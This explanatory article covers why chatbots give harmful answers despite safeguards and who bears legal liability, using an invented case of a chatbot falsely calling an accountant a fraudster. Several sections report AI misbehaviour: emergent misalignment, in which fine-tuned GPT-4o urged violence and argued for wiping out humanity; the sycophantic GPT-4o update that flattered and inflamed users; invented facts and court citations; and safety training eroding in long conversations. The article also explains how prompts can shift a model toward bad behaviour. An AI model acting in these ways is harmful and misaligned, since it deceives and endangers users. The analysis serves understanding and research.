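# Why language models produce unpredictable outputs despite safety measures, and who is liable for the harm

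## How does a chatbot produce an answer, and what does the law mean by liability?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by calculating how the text so far is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The companies that build them train, instruct and filter them to keep false, dangerous and defamatory text out of the answers, but some still gets through. Liability is legal responsibility for the resulting harm, which usually means paying for it. Courts and legislators are still working out who, if anyone, is liable when no person chose the harmful sentence.

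In an invented case, a shop owner looking for someone to do her books finds a local accountant in an online business directory. The directory's website has a chatbot, which the directory built on a model it rents from an AI company. She types in the accountant's name and asks whether he is reliable. The chatbot replies that he was convicted of fraud in 2019, but he has never been convicted of anything. The shop owner hires someone else and tells two friends why. Some weeks later, the accountant finds out about the chatbot's answer.

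A lawyer who took his case would face three questions. Whose statement was it, given that nobody at the directory or the AI company wrote it or knew of it until he complained? Did the companies take reasonable care, when everyone in the industry knows that language models sometimes produce false statements as fluently as true ones ("hallucinations")? Is a chatbot that does this a defective product, like a kettle with bad wiring, or a sound product that happened to give a bad answer? The answers depend on what happened between the question and the reply.

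### From prompt to answer

The shop owner's question is the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, because the model works from a fixed list of them. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual length of that list at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The list includes the prefix "re", the word "democracy" and the question mark. For every token on the list, the model computes a score for how well it would follow the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The answer ends when the program draws a token that means "stop" or reaches a length limit.

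Krishnamurthy illustrates one step with a simplified list of three tokens. The text so far is "The dog chased", and the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Softmax raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and divides each result by their sum, 11.22. "Cat" gets a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099, so the model picks "cat" in about two runs out of three and "car" in roughly one out of ten.

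One setting, the temperature, controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. The program divides every score by the temperature *T* before it applies softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* with the index *i* is the score of token *i*, and *p* is its probability. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. At 0.5, "cat" rises to 0.86 and "car" drops to 0.02. At 2 the field evens out, with "cat" at 0.50, "ball" at 0.30 and "car" at 0.19. (Krishnamurthy prints somewhat different figures for these last two settings, but they do not follow from his scores.)

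As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the highest-scoring token every time. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as short-sighted, because it finds the best next word without regard to the text as a whole, and prone to flat prose and repetitive loops. Most models therefore sample with a temperature, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Every token then keeps some chance of selection, however small. A developer can allow only the *k* most probable tokens into the draw, which removes most nonsense. This does much less to prevent plausible falsehoods, because "convicted" is a plausible token after the words "in 2019 he was", whether or not it is true.

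The directory may not be able to change these settings. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026. AWS's technical page for customers, *Claude Fable 5*, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset.

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls these steps "chains of thought" and credits them with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding. Customers cannot switch them off in Fable 5. These steps are also made of randomly drawn tokens, so the reply to the shop owner depends on more random picks than she sees. Some chatbots first search the web or a company's files and place what they find next to the prompt, which gives the model better text to continue from. But no step in the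 generating loop checks the finished sentence against a court register.

### Where the scores come from

A language model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rules that produce the result, and another programmer can read them. During the first and longest stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, which predicts each next token. After each batch, a procedure adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to score possible next tokens, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. OpenAI says it pre-trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 10 trillion tokens.

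After this stage, a model continues text well but needs training on feedback to become an assistant. In the most common method, as Krishnamurthy describes it, paid annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings by giving each answer a numerical reward. Further training then adjusts the first model to earn a higher average reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Krishnamurthy compares the penalty to an elastic band, because it lets the annotators' preferences pull the model in a new direction while keeping most of what it learned before. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or code that either runs or fails, a program can replace the annotators and assign the reward.

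The code that generates text in nanoGPT, a small open model that people use for teaching, is only a few lines long. It gets the scores, divides them by the temperature, applies softmax, draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. These lines run the same way whether the answer is a pancake recipe or an accusation of fraud. The difference between the two answers comes entirely from the weights and the text of the conversation. An engineer could not find a line that made the chatbot call the accountant a criminal, because no line of code states what the model will say. This matters for the legal argument later on, since a lawyer looking for a mistake usually hopes to point to a specific one.

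### Where the safeguards act

Developers put safeguards at several points along this path so that one might catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "defence-in-depth", a term from engineering.

The earliest safeguard is the choice of training data. Developers filter out some harmful material, and sometimes dangerous knowledge, before training. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the removal of child sexual abuse material. Such a filter leaves in newspaper reports of fraud trials, which is reasonable because a model with no information about fraud would be of little use to an accountant.

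Safety training comes next, using the same feedback methods to make wanted behaviour more likely and unwanted behaviour rarer. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's work with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, on how the model should respond to people who talk about self-harm. The aim was to get a careful answer where a cruder approach would have produced a flat refusal. In the toy example, safety training changes the scores, moving probability from some continuations to others.

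The developer tests the result before release. Anthropic uses prompts that plainly break its rules, ambiguous prompts and long conversations. Its own models grade the replies, with human review as a check. Testing does not itself change an answer, but after a bad test result the developer may revise an earlier layer or add a new one. Before launching a tool for operating computers, Anthropic found that the tool could help people send spam, so it built new detection methods and gave itself the option of disabling the tool for suspicious accounts.

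Once the model is in service, the provider or the business running the chatbot can guide its answers with a system prompt, a block of instructions placed ahead of the user's words. The prompt might tell the model to answer politely, stick to questions about the business's listings, and not comment on anyone's criminal record. It changes the text that the model continues from, not the model's weights. Providers also use it to respond to suspected misuse. For example, if Anthropic's systems flag a user as possibly seeking spam or malware, they can add instructions to the system prompt in the middle of a conversation.

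Filters are separate programs that check prompts and answers. On Fable 5 they can block a prompt before the model generates anything, or cut an answer off partway through. The blocking filters described on AWS's page cover hazardous material in cybersecurity and biology, and a false sentence about an accountant falls into neither category. Anthropic's filters are versions of Claude that the company has instructed or specially trained to spot particular kinds of violation, so their judgments are also learned from examples.

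Monitoring after release is the last safety layer, and it mostly comes too late to help the person in the first harmful conversation. Anthropic groups conversations by topic to see how common a given harm is, and summarises activity across an account to find misuse that looks innocent in any single message. It can then warn or ban users, or correct the next version. OpenAI goes further with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers let the model use tools. A directory's chatbot that only answers questions about local tradesmen might not use tools, so this monitoring might not cover it.

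### What the accountant would have to prove

The accountant has no contract with either company, so his claim would most likely be in tort. A tort is an act or failure to act that causes harm for which the law gives the injured person a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a short guide by Congress's research staff for its members, says tort law is meant to compensate injured people, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case, so the answer may differ between states.

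Negligence, the most familiar tort, means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person (the plaintiff) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care not to harm people in the plaintiff's position, that the defendant breached this duty by acting carelessly, that the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law recognises, and that the breach caused the damage. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough that it is fair to hold the defendant responsible. This second requirement typically limits liability to foreseeable harm, meaning harm of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have expected.

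The accountant would have trouble with the third element because what he lost was business. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to consider negligence claims for purely economic loss than for injury to people or property. Someone hospitalized after following a chatbot's wrong advice about medicines would not have that problem.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay if its activity or product caused the harm, however careful it was. The main example is products liability, where the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. The defect may be a manufacturing error in a single unit, such as a loose wire in one kettle, or a design flaw shared by every kettle of that model. One reason for strict liability is that a business can usually bear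 the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the customer. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) dates the spread of strict liability for products to the 1960s and adds that many states have passed laws since the 1980s to limit what plaintiffs can recover.

Defamation, a false spoken or written statement that harms another person's reputation, fits the accountant's complaint best. The statement has to reach somebody other than its subject, and here it reached the shop owner. The Congressional Research Service lists defamation among the intentional torts, which is an odd label for a sentence no one intended, but in American courts a private person need not prove that the speaker meant to do harm.

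If the plaintiff wins, the court awards damages, the legal term for money paid for an injury. Compensatory damages are meant to return the plaintiff to the position he was in before the injury. In exceptional cases, where the defendant behaved especially badly, the court can add punitive damages.

### Provider, deployer and user

He also has to decide whom to sue. The chatbot is not a person and has no money. An employer is liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, but a chatbot is not an employee either. That leaves the people and companies connected with the chatbot as possible defendants.

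The AI company is the provider, which develops the model or offers it to the public under its own name. The directory is the deployer, a business that builds another company's model into its own service, as an airline might for its support desk. The shop owner is the user, who types the prompt and reads the answer. Sometimes the provider also runs the service, as OpenAI does when someone uses ChatGPT directly.

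The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, divides these roles slightly differently. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. A directory that launches a chatbot under its own brand may therefore count as the chatbot's provider, while the AI company remains the provider of the model inside it. The Act's term for a firm in the directory's position is "downstream provider". A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The shop owner may therefore be a deployer herself, because she was choosing an accountant for her business.

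The split between the companies matters partly because neither controls the whole path from prompt to answer. The provider chose the training data, did the safety training and runs the model's filters, but it has probably never heard of the directory's customers. The directory knows its customers and writes the system prompt, but has few other ways to steer the model. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, tells them that they can no longer write the opening words of the model's reply and should put instructions in the system prompt instead.

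## Why does a model give answers that nobody chose?

The chatbot's false sentence about the accountant could have three causes. The model may have picked a wrong answer by chance, though it would usually answer correctly. The wording of the question, or something else in the prompt, may have led the model away from its normal answer. Or training may have left the model with a tendency that its developer did not know about or had not managed to remove, such as guessing about people who rarely appear in its training data. Engineers could remove chance almost entirely, but the model would run somewhat more slowly. They can reduce unwanted tendencies and sensitivity to wording, but nobody knows how to eliminate either.

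### Chance

Sampling is the obvious source of chance and the easier one to remove. A computer produces its "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed, so a provider that saved the seed could repeat every draw. At a temperature of zero, the model doesn't draw at random, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

Even at temperature zero, where a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's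 date of birth. They first differed at token 103, in naming his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. This shifts the scores slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that different token. The shop owner's answer may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

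Thinking Machines Lab showed that the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time, as long as the batch doesn't change. Engineers had often blamed the varying answers on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The lab's researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after the team improved one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this fix.

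*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips change a model's answers, as the batch does. The effect was worse in models that write out intermediate steps, where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different line of reasoning. To reproduce a disputed answer in court, a provider would need the same chips, software, weights and full prompt.

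Repeatable answers are useful for that kind of investigation, but they can still be false. Suppose the directory's chatbot has a 5% chance of inventing the fraud conviction. With sampling, about five of every 100 people who ask the question will read the invention. Without sampling, everyone who enters exactly the same prompt gets the model's top-scoring answer, so probably none of the 100 will read the invention, but all of them will if it is the top-scoring answer.

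Chance still affects models' answers to easy questions in late 2026. Google DeepMind's test *Humanity's First Exam* measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scores 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

### Small differences in the prompt

A fully deterministic model would still surprise its maker, because nobody can try every prompt. With a list of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even ten sensible choices at each position would give 10<sup>20</sup> prompts, and a tester who ran a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Real prompts are also much longer than 20 tokens. They include the deployer's system prompt, the conversation so far and sometimes pages from the web, so the exact text the model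 received when the shop owner asked her question had probably never existed before.

Manufacturers of ordinary products can't test every case either. They rely on similar conditions giving similar results. A shelf that holds 50 kilograms, for example, will also hold 49. Developers of language models can't rely on this. In the Feynman test, a difference in the last digits of a score was enough to make the text diverge, and changing a word is a much larger difference than that.

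A model can also have weak spots where a person would not look for them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. A model like this works with tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not with separate letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out first and counted reliably. Developers can often repair such a weakness once somebody finds it, but the repair doesn't help them find the next one.

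### Training that spreads

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. They then asked it about other things. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the results: the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity. None of this was in the fine-tuning data. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intended.

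The effect varied with the questions and the model. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out this gap in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both very large, showed it consistently. They also found that the models learned the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. In five of the seven training runs where it appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

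In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects had the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money fast by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

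To find out why, Wang's team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate patterns. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for patterns that had become more active. They labelled one that stood out a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned versions reduced the misbehaviour. On this account, the model had already learned from its pre-training text how unpleasant characters talk, and fine-tuning on bad answers made it more likely to talk that way. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this by tracing similar patterns in open models to web texts about villains and domination.

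Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They think the bad behaviour spreads to whatever the model internally represents as similar to the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of that data. Prompts closer to the centre later drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). They found no such pattern when they prompted a model to play an evil character. When they rewrote the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content, the effect fell by about half.

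If Li's team is right, a developer could estimate before training which kinds of question are at risk. That would be relevant to what a court could expect the developer to foresee. But the simple distance did not predict how rephrasing a prompt or adding random tokens to it changed the amount of misbehaviour, although a more elaborate measure did fairly well. A developer also has no reason to run the calculation unless it suspects a problem with the data.

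These experiments mostly used data that researchers had deliberately made bad. With natural, human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when fine-tuning had made the model slightly incoherent or when the original model was already slightly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that how quickly models appeared to recover after retraining depended largely on the length of the example answers. So a directory that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own business listings probably won't make it broadly misaligned. Still, Domingues and colleagues conclude that researchers don't yet know why narrow training has such broad effects. They also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment score misbehaved in quite different ways, so a deployer may learn little from a single test score about what to expect.

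In the best-known commercial case, which involved no bad data, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

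OpenAI had developed several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch generally looked good. The safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured flattery, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up signal that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, and later called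 this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it could see the flattery in real use. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

More importantly for the accountant, OpenAI admitted in the same account that it had mainly used its tests for hallucination and deception to track progress, and had not treated a bad result as a direct reason to stop a launch. It promised to change that.

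### Why models invent facts

Much of hallucination follows from statistics, so researchers understand it better than emergent misalignment. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in the right season.

A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so the model has to guess any date that was not in its training text. A method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing can estimate how often it will face a birthday it has not seen. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose a training text mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local people once each. Two of the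 ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the estimate is that 20% of further mentions would concern somebody new. A model that imitates this text will also state birthdays for people it has no information about, and with 365 dates to choose from, those guesses will nearly always be wrong.

For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability. For birthdays it is:

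$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, *N* is the number of examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. With *s* at 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, leaving a minimum error rate of 18%. With a million examples the minimum is just under 8%, so the rule of thumb "20% seen once, at least 20% wrong" applies to very large amounts of text.

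The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because a badly calibrated model could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. So these errors appear even when pre-training works as intended and every sentence in the training text is true.

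Kalai and Vempala had published an earlier version of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, extend that version to show that once a model produces statements that were not in its training data, more data alone cannot end hallucination. But their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays and the criminal records of little-known accountants, but it describes arithmetic poorly, because a model can correctly add two numbers whose sum it has never seen.

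Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their limit applies to the model at the end of pre-training. Later training could teach it to abstain, but they argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

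Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it scores 70 and makes 30 false statements, whereas if it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it scores 60 and makes none. A developer that wants to top the rankings will prefer a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its formula yields 3.) Always guessing then scores −20, while answering "I don't know" still scores 60.

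The latest figures suggest that models can learn to abstain. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In June 2026 the rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026). By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4.2% on version 1.1 of the test, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The comparison with the June figures is rough because the test had changed version in between.

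These percentages are shares of the questions a model didn't get right. If two models each get 50 of 100 questions right, a rate of 86% means 43 false answers from one, and a rate of 4.2% means about two from the other. The second model has the same knowledge as the first but guesses less often.

Models do worse on some other tests, which measure errors differently. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, when set to low reasoning effort, still made factual errors in 16.7% of its answers on the company's internal tests, down from 53.6%.

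### A proposed tipping point

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, March 2026), a paper aimed at lawyers, offers a different explanation for invented court decisions. It argues that a model can write correctly for a while, then cross a threshold and start fabricating at a step that can be calculated in advance, so the inventions are not random glitches. The paper's example is based on *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

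The paper reduces the language model to a single attention head, the component that decides how much weight each earlier token gets. It sorts all content into four types, each represented by a pair of numbers: neutral facts (0.4, −0.3), correct law (0.8, 0), an unsettled legal question (−0.2, −0.2) and a falsehood (0.9, 0.5). At each step, the program takes a weighted average of everything written so far. It then scores each type by multiplying its two numbers by the corresponding numbers in the average and adding the products, and picks the type with the highest score. Given a prompt of two facts and two unsettled questions, the program produces two more facts and six pieces of correct law. It then picks the falsehood, which scores 0.477 against 0.472 for correct law.

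The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on numbers that the researchers chose by hand, and they did not test a real language model. As correct law accumulates, the average moves towards (0.8, 0). At that point a falsehood scores 0.72 and correct law 0.64, purely because the falsehood's first number is 0.9 and correct law's is 0.8. The researchers built the toy model so that a long enough run of correct text must end in a falsehood. If the falsehood's first number were 0.7, the tipping point would never come.

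In the paper's own example, the unsettled question delays the fabrication. The falsehood comes after six pieces of correct law when the prompt includes the two pieces of unsettled question, and after two when it doesn't. This contradicts another claim in the paper, that the unsettled question is the main destabilising element.

Giving falsehoods their own pair of numbers is also a problem because an invented case name consists of the same sort of tokens as a real one, and the paper doesn't show that a language model separates the two this way. The example also leaves out sampling.

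Restrepo and colleagues acknowledge that their model is deliberately simple. They say their main legal conclusion, that lawyers must answer for what they file, rests on existing professional rules. They also use the tipping point to argue that fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk". The statistical account by Kalai and colleagues supports that claim much better, and so does the number of known cases. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier.

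## Why do safety training and filters not remove harmful outputs altogether?

Developers know that their models invent facts, and they train against this as well as against abuse and dangerous advice. Safety training makes such answers rarer but seldom makes them impossible, partly because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If further training lowered the score of "car" in the earlier example from 0.1 to −10, its probability would drop from about one in ten to about one in 220,000. A service that reached this point a billion times would still write "car" about 4,500 times.

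Sampling that excludes the least probable tokens stops a model from writing a particular word at one step, but the model can still express the same meaning. For example, a model that can't write "convicted" can still write "found guilty" or "served a sentence for".

Feedback training also has fewer examples to correct when a behaviour is rare, because it grades only answers that the model produces. If one answer in a million falsely accuses someone of a crime, a batch of 100,000 graded answers has about a 90% chance of containing no such accusation, in which case training on that batch does not make the accusation less likely. Developers compensate by collecting prompts that trigger the behaviour more often, but they can only collect prompts that somebody has thought of.

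### One part in a million

A low average rate can also hide a high rate in particular conversations. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first formal statement of this problem. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some scale of behaviour, such as politeness or honesty, and take the average score of the sentences a model produces as the measure of how well it behaves. They then describe the model as a mixture of two components:

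$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here *P* with the minus sign is an ill-behaved component, *P* with the plus sign is a well-behaved one, and α is the share of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. The idea is that the training text came from many sources, some careful and some careless, and that what the model learned from them can be sorted into two groups. These groups are not separate modules inside the model. Safety training makes α small.

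A prompt changes the shares. Someone who picks up a loose page and reads "the party of the first part" will suspect that it comes from a contract, and each further sentence of that kind strengthens the suspicion. A language model's probabilities shift in a similar way, because it continues the text it has in front of it. In the mixture, the odds follow Bayes' rule, where *s* is the text so far:

$$\frac{\text{share of ill-behaved}}{\text{share of well-behaved}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

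Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of the conversation is ten times more likely under the ill-behaved component. Each sentence then multiplies that component's odds by ten. The odds are about one in 100,000 after one sentence and one in 1,000 after three. They are even after six sentences, and a hundred to one in favour of bad behaviour after eight.

Safety training that cut α a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, would raise the number of sentences needed to make the odds even only from six to nine. If each sentence favoured the ill-behaved component by only 10%, it would take about 145 sentences to reach even odds from an α of one in a million.

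The main theorem generalises this. If α is above zero, however small, some prompt can bring the model's average behaviour as close as one likes to the level of the ill-behaved component. Wolf and colleagues prove related results for three common safeguards. A system prompt like the directory's gives only limited protection. Keeping each of the user's messages short doesn't solve the problem, because the shift can build up over a conversation. Generating several answers and picking the best-behaved one doesn't guarantee a good answer either.

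The theorem rests on assumptions that a real product may not meet. The ill-behaved component must have some weight to start with. The two components must also stay distinguishable, so that however long the text gets, the next sentence gives, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence about which one it came from. The results on system prompts and conversations also assume a limit on how much that evidence varies. The model's weights must not change while people use it, which is true of an ordinary chatbot.

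A developer might try to get α to zero by removing the relevant material from the training data. This could plausibly work for specialised technical knowledge, but it won't work for a false accusation of fraud, because a model can assemble one from words that are common in newspapers.

A provider can also avoid this result by limiting the length of conversations, since the theorem allows a prompt to be as long as necessary. In the case where each sentence adds 10%, a service that ended conversations after 100 sentences would leave the ill-behaved component with a share of about 1.4%, well short of even odds.

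The most promising way around this problem is for developers to train a model to become more careful when a conversation takes a bad turn. In the mixture, bad sentences always make more bad sentences likelier, but a real model trained this way may have no component that keeps behaving badly whatever the text says. Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Meta's LLaMA models and saw the predicted drift towards the badly behaved component, but those models are now more than three years old.

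They also report, as a preliminary finding, that safety training seemed to make unwanted behaviour easier to distinguish from the rest. In the formula, this reduces the number of sentences needed to elicit that behaviour. If training cut α from one in a million to one in a billion, but each sentence then raised the odds of the behaviour a hundredfold instead of tenfold, five sentences would be enough to elicit it, one fewer than before.

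In the accountant example, the main theorem shows that a prompt that leads to harmful output exists. It doesn't give the probability that a shop owner with an ordinary question will type one. Estimating that probability is a forecasting problem.

### Learning from the prompt

*The Alignment Problem in Context* (Millière, 2023) argues that making a model less sensitive to what people type would destroy much of what makes it useful. The argument starts from in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone. For example, someone can type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and get its translation. The model's weights don't change, so what it picked up doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Before large language models, developers usually had to train a separate model for each such task.

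Language models that can adopt any task, tone or set of premises a user supplies can also adopt harmful ones. Millière concludes that this problem is "intrinsically difficult to solve without severely undermining their capabilities". Ranking harmlessness above helpfulness is simple to state, but he finds it surprisingly hard to put into practice, given how language models work and how developers train them.

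The directory's system prompt works only because of in-context learning, in which the model adapts its output to the text it is given. The shop owner also depends on this when she explains that she runs a bakery and needs help with payroll. But if she adds that her cousin heard something bad about this accountant, that remark also becomes part of the text the model continues, and it makes an answer about misconduct more likely even though she isn't trying to trick the model.

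Millière's argument about where the weakness comes from is persuasive. It is less informative about how much usefulness a developer must give up for a given gain in safety, since two effects can share a cause without changing in proportion. A person can learn to follow directions and still refuse some of them. Developers have to find out by trying whether they can teach a model to tell reliably which directions to follow, and long conversations have been one of the harder tests.

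### Long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, after cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute mental health crises. The company acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that broke OpenAI's rules. The company also admitted that its filter had let through content it should have blocked, usually because the filter rated the content as less serious than it was.

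OpenAI did not explain why training weakens in this way. One possible cause is the drift that Wolf and colleagues describe. Another is that developers may train and test mostly on short exchanges, which would leave them knowing much less about a model's hundredth reply than about its first.

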